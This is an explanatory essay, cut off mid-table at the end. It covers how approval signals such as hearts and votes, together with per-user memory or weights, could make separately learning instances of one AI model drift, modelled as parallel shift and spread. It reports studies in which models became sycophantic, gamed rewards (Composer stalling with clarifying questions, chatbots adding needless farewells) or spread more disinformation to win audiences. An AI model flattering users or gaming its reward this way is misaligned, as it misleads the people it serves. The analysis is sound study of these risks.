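# How user approval shapes many separately learning instances of one AI model

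## Instances of one model that learn after release

A photographer and an accountant sign up for the same AI assistant on the same day. They start with the same system, but after several months of regular use they have two different ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a few free days in Singapore at the end of a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and then either the botanic gardens or the beach. With memory of earlier chats about wildlife photography, air conditioning and quiet dinners, it suggests a bird park and a night safari, and advises against the beach resort.

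The feature is meant to produce such differences. But suppose each person also thanks the assistant when it praises their work and argues when it finds fault. Both assistants might then become more flattering, one while planning safaris and the other while checking spreadsheets. How will the two assistants differ after a year, and what changes will they share?

After a developer releases a model, copies of it may go on learning from different people. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and the *release checkpoint* is the one from which every user's copy starts. An *instance* is one running copy of the model together with whatever it has learned since release. "Running copy" is slightly loose, since a company's servers use the same weights to answer millions of people. For now, instances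 differ mostly in the extra material that the system loads along with each user's messages. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, so one release can have a very large number of instances.

Much of what an instance can learn from its user is what the user likes. An *approval signal* is any sign of liking that the instance can learn from: a thumbs-up, a heart reaction, a continued conversation, a return visit the next day. Approval may reward good answers, but it may also reward two less welcome habits. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising the user when the facts warrant correction or doubt. *Engagement-seeking* is behaviour that prolongs or increases use whether or not it serves the user, such as ending every answer with a teaser for the next one.

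### Three levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a deployed system can learn by where the learning is stored. Its baseline is a frozen system, which has the same distribution of possible outputs for a given input, no matter who sends it or when. Two users of a frozen system can still get different answers to the same question, because the model picks its words partly at random.

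A learning system's internal state can change after each exchange, based on the input, the system's own output and any feedback that follows. In the paper's notation, $z_{s,t}$ is the state after turn $t$ of session $s$, and the system draws its answer to an input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, $z_{0,0}$.

*In-context learning* uses only the current conversation. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation so far in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. If the accountant calls a blunt critique unfair, that complaint affects later replies in the same session. What the model learns this way does not persist after the session ends, and it stays with one user.

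*Storage-based learning* adds an external store that the system can write to and read in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. The most familiar example is notes about a user, but a store can also hold instructions that a coding agent keeps for its next task, or documents that a system searches before it answers. A store can serve one person or a whole company, so this kind of learning can be separate or central.

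*Parameter-based learning* changes the system's parameters after release, most importantly the weights. A developer could do this separately for each user, giving each a different model, or centrally, giving everyone the same new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user deliberately starts) and the release of new versions, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience.

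Learning is also easier to undo at some levels than at others. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2026, points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that if a system retrieves something harmful from a store, its operator can delete the document. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The weights also hold the model's safety training, which isn't separated from everything else the model has learned, so new learning can overwrite it.

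### What is in use in late 2026

Stored memory is now common. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, at first mainly as a list of facts that users asked it to save. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws memories from past chats without being asked. In June 2026 the company rebuilt memory around that process. It released the new version first to paying users in the United States, and a roughly fivefold cut in computing cost allowed it to plan a release to free users within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the possible sources of memory include past chats, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail.

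Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also has memory. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for free and individual paying users, but saving sensitive topics is off by default. Workplaces have been slower to follow, but Anthropic now starts memory on for members of most organisations created since October 31, 2026, if the organisation's owner allows it.

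An assistant's memory can record what a user approves of even if the user never presses a feedback button. OpenAI wants memory to carry forward instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), stated preferences and preferences that the user only implies. A user's liking for encouragement could be stored in any of these forms, which may make the assistant more likely to agree with the user.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, explains that praising a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights. Approval usually affects the weights indirectly, when the developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it to everybody. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". One conversation can therefore both add to the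 photographer's private store and help train the weights that the accountant will use next year.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, from users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. (RL is reinforcement learning, training in which a numerical reward makes some behaviour more likely.) Cursor serves the current version of the model, collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from people's interactions with it and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result. In a live comparison, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, its autocomplete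 model, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer is a commercial product whose weights are updated from user approval, but the updates go to one central model. Separate weights for each user are still mainly a research topic. At the start of 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected continual weight learning at scale to be well in the future for frontier models. Given Composer, that seems too strong as a claim about all deployed models, but it still fits separate weights for each person. Pacchiardi and colleagues also list weight changes after deployment as under research, in contrast to memory. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would be a step towards separate learning, though for companies rather than individuals.

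Controlling what an instance learns after release is probably a bigger obstacle than storing it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model, and Transformer compares the memory one such add-on needs to that of a short phone video. But neural networks tend to lose old knowledge abruptly as they learn new material, and a model that updated on every piece of feedback would be easy for malicious users to corrupt. Even well-meaning users could wear away its original training.

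Google has published two designs intended to avoid this forgetting. Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module changes its own weights in real time in response to unexpected input. Nested Learning uses fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that remain stable. HOPE, a model Google built on Nested Learning, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

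### Learning and selection

A population of instances can change through *selection*, in which people copy some instances and drop others, even if no instance learns anything. Suppose a firm runs ten customer-service instances of one model, each with its own memory store. In a test of 100 false customer claims, five instances accept 20 each and the other five accept 40 each. Customers rate the more agreeable instances higher, so the firm replaces the other five with copies of them. This replacement alone raises the average number of false claims accepted from 30 to 40.

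Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying, and the firm's example would not be a case of selection if any of them were missing. If all ten instances had accepted 30 claims each, there would have been no variation to select from. If the five agreeable instances had got their scores because of pushier customers, and not because of anything in their stores, the copies would not have inherited the trait. If the firm had copied instances at random, the average would have had no tendency to rise.

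In writing about groups of AI systems, the term "selection pressure" often has a wider meaning that covers any force that shapes how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to their environment. This includes ordinary training, which adjusts weights towards a goal, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy. The wider meaning is useful, but it obscures the different effects of learning and selection on variety. Learning from separate users can make identical instances differ. Selection requires existing differences and tends to eliminate them if nothing renews them, as it did in the firm, where ten instances of two kinds became ten of one kind.

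### Parallel shift and spread

All instances of a release start identical, so the differences between them can only grow at first.

People who worry about flattering assistants usually fear that all the instances will move in the same direction away from the release checkpoint. That movement is a *parallel shift*. "Convergence" is an awkward word for it, because things converge when they begin apart and come closer together, and instances of one release have to move apart before they can do that. *Spread* is how much the instances differ from one another at a given time.

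Both are easy to write down for a single trait. Let $x_0$ be the release checkpoint's score, for example the number of false statements out of 100 that it accepts from a user, and let $x_i(t)$ be the score of instance $i$ at time $t$. With $N$ instances and an average score of $\bar{x}(t)$, the average shift is

$$m(t) = \bar{x}(t) - x_0,$$

and the spread, as a variance, is

$$s^2(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i(t) - \bar{x}(t)\big)^2.$$

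The average squared distance of the instances from the release checkpoint equals $m^2 + s^2$, so any movement away from the checkpoint is shift, spread, or both. An average can rise because one instance moves a long way and the rest don't move. A shift is parallel only if nearly all the instances move in the same direction.

Suppose the release checkpoint accepts 10 false statements. After six months, the photographer's instance accepts 30 and the accountant's accepts 20. The average has risen by 15 since release, and each instance is 5 from the average. After a year, the scores are 60 and 30, so the average has risen by 35 and each instance is 15 from it. The two instances have become less alike, and both have become much more sycophantic. If the scores later reach 98 and 96, the average will have risen by 87, and each instance will be only 1 from it because both scores are near the maximum.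 The instances converge in the ordinary sense only during this last period.

The answer can also differ from trait to trait. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate a system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) from the particular facts it has stored. The photographer's instance has stored a camera model and the accountant's has stored a tax deadline, so their stored facts differ almost from the first day. This isn't evidence that their propensities differ, because two instances with no stored facts in common could still agree with their users equally often.

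Central learning gives the clearest example of a model's behaviour changing for all users without diverging between them. At one point Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Editing rates fell until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. Everyone on a given checkpoint had the same weights, so they all got a model with this habit, and the weights added no differences between users.

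Instances that learn separately could in principle undergo a similar shift without exchanging anything. Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies people. Most users who push back against a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less. If each user had a separate copy with its own weights, each user who pushed back would train their copy to refuse less, and the copies would differ mainly in how much their refusals had declined.

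Small differences between copies may be due to chance. With 100 test questions and a true acceptance rate of 10%, chance alone moves a score by about 3 points either way, so two untouched copies could easily score 8 and 13. For stored memory, a baseline is available. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an unpersonalised option that leaves out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and anyone who puts the same questions to that version and to their usual one can see roughly what the stored material has changed. This comparison doesn't show what the developer has changed in the shared weights. Measuring that would require access to the older checkpoint.

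It is harder to say how fast spread grows after release. Small differences between two users' histories might stay small, or they might multiply as tiny errors do in a weather forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues think multiplication is plausible at all three levels. They think it equally plausible that learning systems have attractors, patterns of behaviour that many different histories lead into and that are hard to leave. Stored material can reinforce itself by affecting what a system retrieves, and user feedback can deepen the pattern by rewarding its typical outputs. A single attractor that drew in most instances would eventually reduce spread, while several would leave the instances in separate clusters. The paper proposes to find out which of these happens in a given system by running it through long simulated histories before release.

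## What user approval rewards

Whether separately learning instances shift together depends on how far their users like the same things. Take one trait, such as praising the user's work, and let $b_i$ be the extra approval that user $i$ gives to answers with that trait over answers without it. These numbers split into an average and each user's departure from it:

$$b_i = \bar{b} + d_i.$$

If nearly all the $b_i$ are positive, the trait raises approval from nearly every user, and $\bar{b}$ measures a *shared component* of the approval signal. The departures $d_i$ are the *user-specific component*. The average alone can mislead. If every user gives praise 2 extra points, $\bar{b}$ is 2. If half of them give it 10 extra points and the other half take 6 away, $\bar{b}$ is also 2, but half the instances would learn to flatter and half would learn to stop. Most published data on approval are averages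 over votes or messages, so they only partly show what user approval rewards.

### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training a chatbot to win heart reactions. Meta AI users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and do so on about 0.1% of messages.

The team compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking how well each predicted retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Controlling for first-day usage, a rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are only correlations. People who like a chatbot immediately may both leave hearts and come back, even if the hearted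 messages did nothing to bring them back. But the team chose hearts partly because they predicted retention, and a developer who chooses an approval signal this way rewards engagement to some degree.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to estimate how likely a message is to receive a heart. They trained it on a million messages, 10% of them with hearts so that it had enough examples to learn from. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Some of that success may reflect the type of conversation rather than the answer, because people leave hearts far more often in some kinds of chat than in others. A second check avoids this problem by using the model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate when real users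 tried them. The reward model saw the conversation but not who the user was, so much of what earns hearts must be the same across users.

Three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters then learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. At each step, the model generated four candidate answers and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

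| Version | Weight on hearts | Heart rate against baseline | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

A 28% rise means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. With this many prompts, that rise is too large to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send dozens.

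The introduction to the paper describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is generous. Helpfulness fell in both versions, and the rate of safety violations rose by more than a percentage point. (Han and colleagues also express the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but the zero point of such a score is arbitrary, so the percentages mean little.)

The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks and almost no change in length. The aggressive version also produced farewells when users weren't ending the chat. People often leave a heart as they close a chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, and the model learned to produce them. In one conversation, it responded to repeated lines of gibberish by wishing the user a good rest of the day.

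Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is nearly the opposite of seeking engagement, even though the team had picked a signal that predicted retention. If the model had instead been rewarded when users continued the conversation, a needless goodbye would have lowered its reward. So even if users have similar tastes, the habit that spreads to all instances depends on which sign of approval the developer records.

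Each version used one set of weights for everyone assigned to it, so it could gain hearts only by appealing to tastes that many users share or that show in the conversation itself. The 28% increase is evidence that such tastes exist. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which suggests that an accountant who only checks spreadsheets would push an instance in this direction less than a lonely user would. Han and colleagues break the gains down by use but not by user, and hearts are so rare that a minority of enthusiasts could account for most of the increase. The study also measured tone but not agreement with false statements, which a cheerful assistant can still correct.

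### How much people prefer agreement

Evidence about agreement itself comes mostly from preference data, which records which of several answers a person chose. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and identified such data as a likely cause. In one widely used dataset, people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Many people concluded from this that human feedback teaches models to flatter because humans like flattery.

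Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) give a more limited account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They object that agreement is often correct, as when a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun. They therefore had an AI grader judge how valid each user's claim was and how agreeable each answer was, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader judged nearly 42,000 interactions from three datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers who played the part of the user. On the Chatbot Arena website, people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

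| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less), in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

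The overall margins are small, and in all three datasets the margin is larger on valid factual claims, where agreement is warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement directly and found it more often in preferred answers than in their rivals, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to push back wrongly against a sound claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of being corrected when one is right.

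The last row of the table is the exception. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morals or other people, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points, but in Community Alignment it lost by 2.3 points.

Several differences between the datasets could explain this. A Chatbot Arena voter who has just complained unfairly about a sister has a stake in how the answers treat that complaint. A Community Alignment annotator works on a project about values and may take a more detached view. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then shares any misconception in the prompt. They have not tested this, and Community Alignment fits it poorly, since its annotators also started their own conversations.

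The datasets also differ in the answers people choose between. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model for four answers that represent diverse values, and those answers were usually equally agreeable (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The ties don't explain the whole gap, because among pairs that did differ in agreeability, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

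Community Alignment also shows the bias. Among its American annotators, the more agreeable answer won by 10 points on invalid factual claims, though in only 375 comparisons. The results also depend on the grader, which adds some uncertainty. It matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, but on the preference data three different AI graders agreed only moderately about which answers were inappropriately agreeable. All three found the same overall direction, with the smallest margin in Community Alignment.

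For an instance that learns from its user, Chatbot Arena is probably the best guide of the three, because the approval comes from the person who made the claim. It is still imperfect, because the voter sees two answers side by side and can compare a flattering answer with a more candid one. The owner of a personal assistant usually sees one answer and may never see the alternative.

Ratings of ordinary conversations also suggest that some users approve of things that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines *disempowerment*, which here means that an assistant distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with Claude that had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. When distortion had actually occurred, ratings were still above average if it affected users' beliefs, but well below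 average if it affected their value judgements or actions. A user who now believes something false has no reason to complain about it, but one who has acted on bad advice may have seen the result.

### Competing for an audience

People who prefer true and agreeable answers can still reward false ones if they can't tell which are true. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories who chose between them.

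El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. They told the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for five kinds of harm.

After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract's paired figures for sales and elections combine a gain from one training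 run with a harm from another, so they should not be read as trade-offs. One trained pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description gave no material. The audience couldn't penalize this invented detail because it saw only the pitches.

Harm rose in 18 of 20 combinations of two models, two methods and five kinds of harm. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one method and to 5.5% with the other, even as the posts became more popular. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, harm rose in only 13 of 20 combinations. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose in every case, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

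A majority vote cancels out individual tastes, so these models learned what their audience had in common. The audience members may have had more in common than real people would, because one model played all 20 of them. But some of what the models learned also appeals to real people, who chose Llama's trained sales pitches over its untrained ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

### Shared manner, different content

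Many people seem to like a warm tone and validation, and people who rate answers to their own questions also seem to dislike refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer wins, after setting aside questions with objectively correct answers. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the strongest effect in that dataset. Meta's reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points, even though the dataset's annotators showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

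But approval also depends on the rater's role. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, and answers that complied lost 14 points. Movva and colleagues found only two preferences that held across datasets, one for direct answers that stay on topic and one for structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Both are mostly harmless. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF's annotators disliked them.

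*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered 89% of the distinct reasons GPT-4o inferred for some 18,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Sharing these categories doesn't mean that people want the same answers. One user can vote for the shorter answer and another for the more thorough one, and both votes fit the list.

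Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with answers written to reflect different values, and found that people within every country disagreed widely about which they preferred. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Movva and colleagues found that a few examples from one annotator improved predictions of that person's later choices, so at least some of this variation is stable enough for an instance to learn.

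Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One user would like an answer that draws on their faith, and another would like a secular one. Two instances that learned from these users would both learn to comfort people, though they would say different things about death.

Agreement works in the same way. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias they study is a preference for whatever stance the user has taken, rather than for one side of a debate. A user who thinks a vaccine is dangerous and a user who thinks it is flawless can both reward an instance for agreeing. The two instances then diverge in what they say about vaccines, but both become more sycophantic.

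### How a weak preference grows

A margin of a few points in human choices need not produce an equally small change in a model. Shapira and colleagues work out why for a standard form of training, which raises the reward while penalising movement away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training reweights the starting model's answers:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

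Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. Now take the simplest case, in which every answer that agrees with a false claim earns $\delta$ more reward than every answer that corrects it. If the starting model agrees with probability $p_0$, the trained model agrees with probability $p_\beta$, where

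$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = e^{\beta\delta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 59% of the time. In the most common type of reward model, $\delta$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.59/0.41)$, or about 0.36. With this mild preference held constant, a model that initially accepts 10 out of 100 false claims would accept about 14 at $\beta = 1$, 41 at $\beta = 5$ and 81 at $\beta = 10$. Meta's experiment is a rough real-world parallel, since raising the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the gain in hearts from about 10% to 28% and made the goodbyes a visible problem. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 fits the same pattern.

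In practice, answers of the same kind get different scores, and under strong optimisation a few agreeable answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. If the starting model almost never agrees with a certain false claim, training has almost no agreement to amplify. Users can also prefer correction to agreement, in which case the same training makes the model more truthful.

Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which a user stated a wrong belief. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the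 others. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall therefore depends partly on what its users ask about.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked this growth during training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions.

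## When separate learners move together and when they move apart

If every user trains a separate instance, a weak preference can grow in many instances at once. A small mathematical model shows how similar those instances stay as they learn. Its numbers keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real assistant.

### One trait

Let $x_i(t)$ be how far instance $i$ has moved on one trait, say flattery, after $t$ steps of learning. Every instance starts at the release checkpoint, so $x_i(0) = 0$. User $i$ has a target $\theta_i$, the level at which more flattery would stop earning approval. (A person can enjoy praise for one photograph in three and tire of praise for all of them.) At each step, the instance closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between its current level and the target. It also gets a random nudge $\varepsilon_i(t)$, which stands for accidents such as the user's mood that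 day:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \eta\big(\theta_i - x_i(t)\big) + \varepsilon_i(t).$$

The nudges are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The target is $\theta_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is the shared component and $u_i$ is the user-specific component, which averages zero across users.

Leave out the nudges for a moment. The gap to the target starts at $\theta_i$ and shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ at each step, so after $t$ steps the instance has reached $\theta_i\,[1-(1-\eta)^t]$. Since the $u_i$ average zero, the average shift is

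$$m(t) = c\,\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big].$$

The spread has two sources. Different targets pull instances apart, which contributes $\mathrm{Var}(u)\,[1-(1-\eta)^t]^2$ to the variance. Each nudge adds a further $\sigma^2$ when it happens, but every later step shrinks the nudge by $1-\eta$ and its variance by $(1-\eta)^2$. Adding up what remains of all $t$ nudges gives a geometric series, and the total is

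$$s^2(t) = \mathrm{Var}(u)\,\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big]^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{1-(1-\eta)^{2t}}{1-(1-\eta)^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $c = 2$, $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the formulas give these values:

| Step | Average shift | Standard deviation | Share of variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 45% |
| 20 | 1.76 | 0.49 | 21% |
| Limit | 2.00 | 0.55 | 17% |

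The instances grow less alike at every step, but nearly all of them move in the same direction, toward more flattery. If the targets and nudges follow bell curves, about 1 instance in 27 is less flattering than the release checkpoint after one step, and about 1 in 5,000 after 20 steps. As the last column shows, most of the differences between instances soon after release are due to chance, and they mainly reflect the users only later.

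To make the units concrete, suppose $x$ adds to the log odds of accepting a false claim, and the release checkpoint accepts 10 false claims out of 100. In the limit, a typical instance accepts about 45, an instance one standard deviation below it accepts about 32, and one a standard deviation above it accepts about 59. A user who compared the last two would notice a large difference, but both accept more than three times as many false claims as the release checkpoint.

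The shift is parallel because $c$ is large relative to the spread. With $c = 0.2$ and everything else unchanged, the average still rises, but 36% of instances end up less flattering than the release checkpoint. (An extra pull back towards the checkpoint would shrink both components.) Most published data on approval are averages, so the ratio of $c$ to the spread is hard to estimate.

Another assumption of the model is that all instances learn at the same speed. But a heavy user gives more feedback than an occasional one, so their instance may learn faster. Suppose two users both have a target of 2, but one instance closes 10% of the remaining gap each period and the other closes 2%. Ignoring the nudges, the instances are at 1.76 and 0.66 after 20 periods, and at 2.00 and 1.73 after 100. They first move apart and then come together, although neither user's taste has changed. A gap between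 a heavy user's assistant and a light user's may therefore be due to different learning speeds.

### Flattery and political opinion

We can add political opinion as a second trait, with the left below 0 and the right above it, and keep the values above for flattery. If users' targets for political opinion average 0 with a variance of 4, then in the limit the instances also average 0 on this trait, with a standard deviation of about 2.01. On flattery they still average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The same learning rule has moved the instances together on flattery and apart on politics.

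A single score for how much the instances have changed would hide this difference. Adding up the squared distances from the release checkpoint on both traits gives a total that is 48% average shift and 52% spread, even though one trait's change is mostly shift and the other's is mostly spread.

The two traits may also be connected, as they were for the two users who disagreed about vaccines. Suppose that each instance expresses a fraction $a$ of its user's political view. The standard deviation of the instances' opinions is then $a$ times that of the users' opinions. If approval raises $a$ from 0.1 to 0.4 in every instance, the spread of the instances' political opinions quadruples without any user changing their mind. Here the parallel shift towards agreement causes the divergence in opinion, so evidence that assistants increasingly differ in their politics would not be a reason to worry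 less about sycophancy.

### When users adapt to their models

So far each user's target has been fixed, but people may also change under the influence of their assistants. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse a system in which authors and models adapt to each other's writing style. They represent a style as a probability distribution over linguistic features, such as how often someone writes "don't" rather than "do not". Author $i$ has a current style $p_i$, a fixed preferred style $r_i$, and a personal model with style $q_i$. All the models start with the same style.

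At each step the author moves part of the way towards a mixture of the preferred style and the model's style:

$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\big[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q_i^t\big].$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the author's speed of adaptation and $\lambda_i$ is conformity, which runs from 0 for an author who ignores the model's style to 1 for an author who would adopt it completely. The model then learns from what people have written:

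$$q_i^{t+1} = \beta\,q_i^t + (1-\beta)\big[\rho\,p_i^{t+1} + (1-\rho)\,P^{t+1}\big].$$

In this equation, $\beta$ is the weight on the model's old style and $P$ is a weighted average of all the authors' styles. The personalisation parameter $\rho$ sets how much each author's writing counts. At $\rho = 1$, the model learns only from its own author. At $\rho = 0$, every model learns from the same average, and since the models also started alike, they remain identical.

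Proposition 3.5 of the paper gives the resting point. As long as every author keeps some pull towards their own preferred style ($\lambda_i < 1$), adapts at all ($\alpha_i > 0$) and has a model that keeps learning ($\beta < 1$), the styles converge to

$$p_i^* = h_i r_i + (1-h_i)P^*, \qquad q_i^* = \rho h_i r_i + (1-\rho h_i)P^*, \qquad h_i = \frac{1-\lambda_i}{1-\rho\lambda_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the share of the preferred style that author $i$ keeps and $P^*$ is the final average. The speeds of adaptation affect how long this takes but not where it ends. The models' starting style also drops out, so in this system the release checkpoint leaves no permanent trace.

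Proposition 3.6 compares personal models with a shared one when all authors have the same conformity $\lambda$. Under a shared model, the final difference between two authors is $1-\lambda$ times the difference between their preferred styles, whether the model stays fixed or keeps retraining on its users. Under personal models, the factor is $h$, which is $1/(1-\rho\lambda)$ times as large. Diversity measured by squared distances is therefore $1/(1-\rho\lambda)^2$ times as large under personal models, or 2.25 times when $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2/3$.

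In an example with two people, the photographer prefers contractions 80% of the time and the accountant 20%. They have equal weight in the average, and conformity is 0.5. The table shows how often each person and each model ends up using contractions.

| | Photographer | Accountant | Photographer's model | Accountant's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
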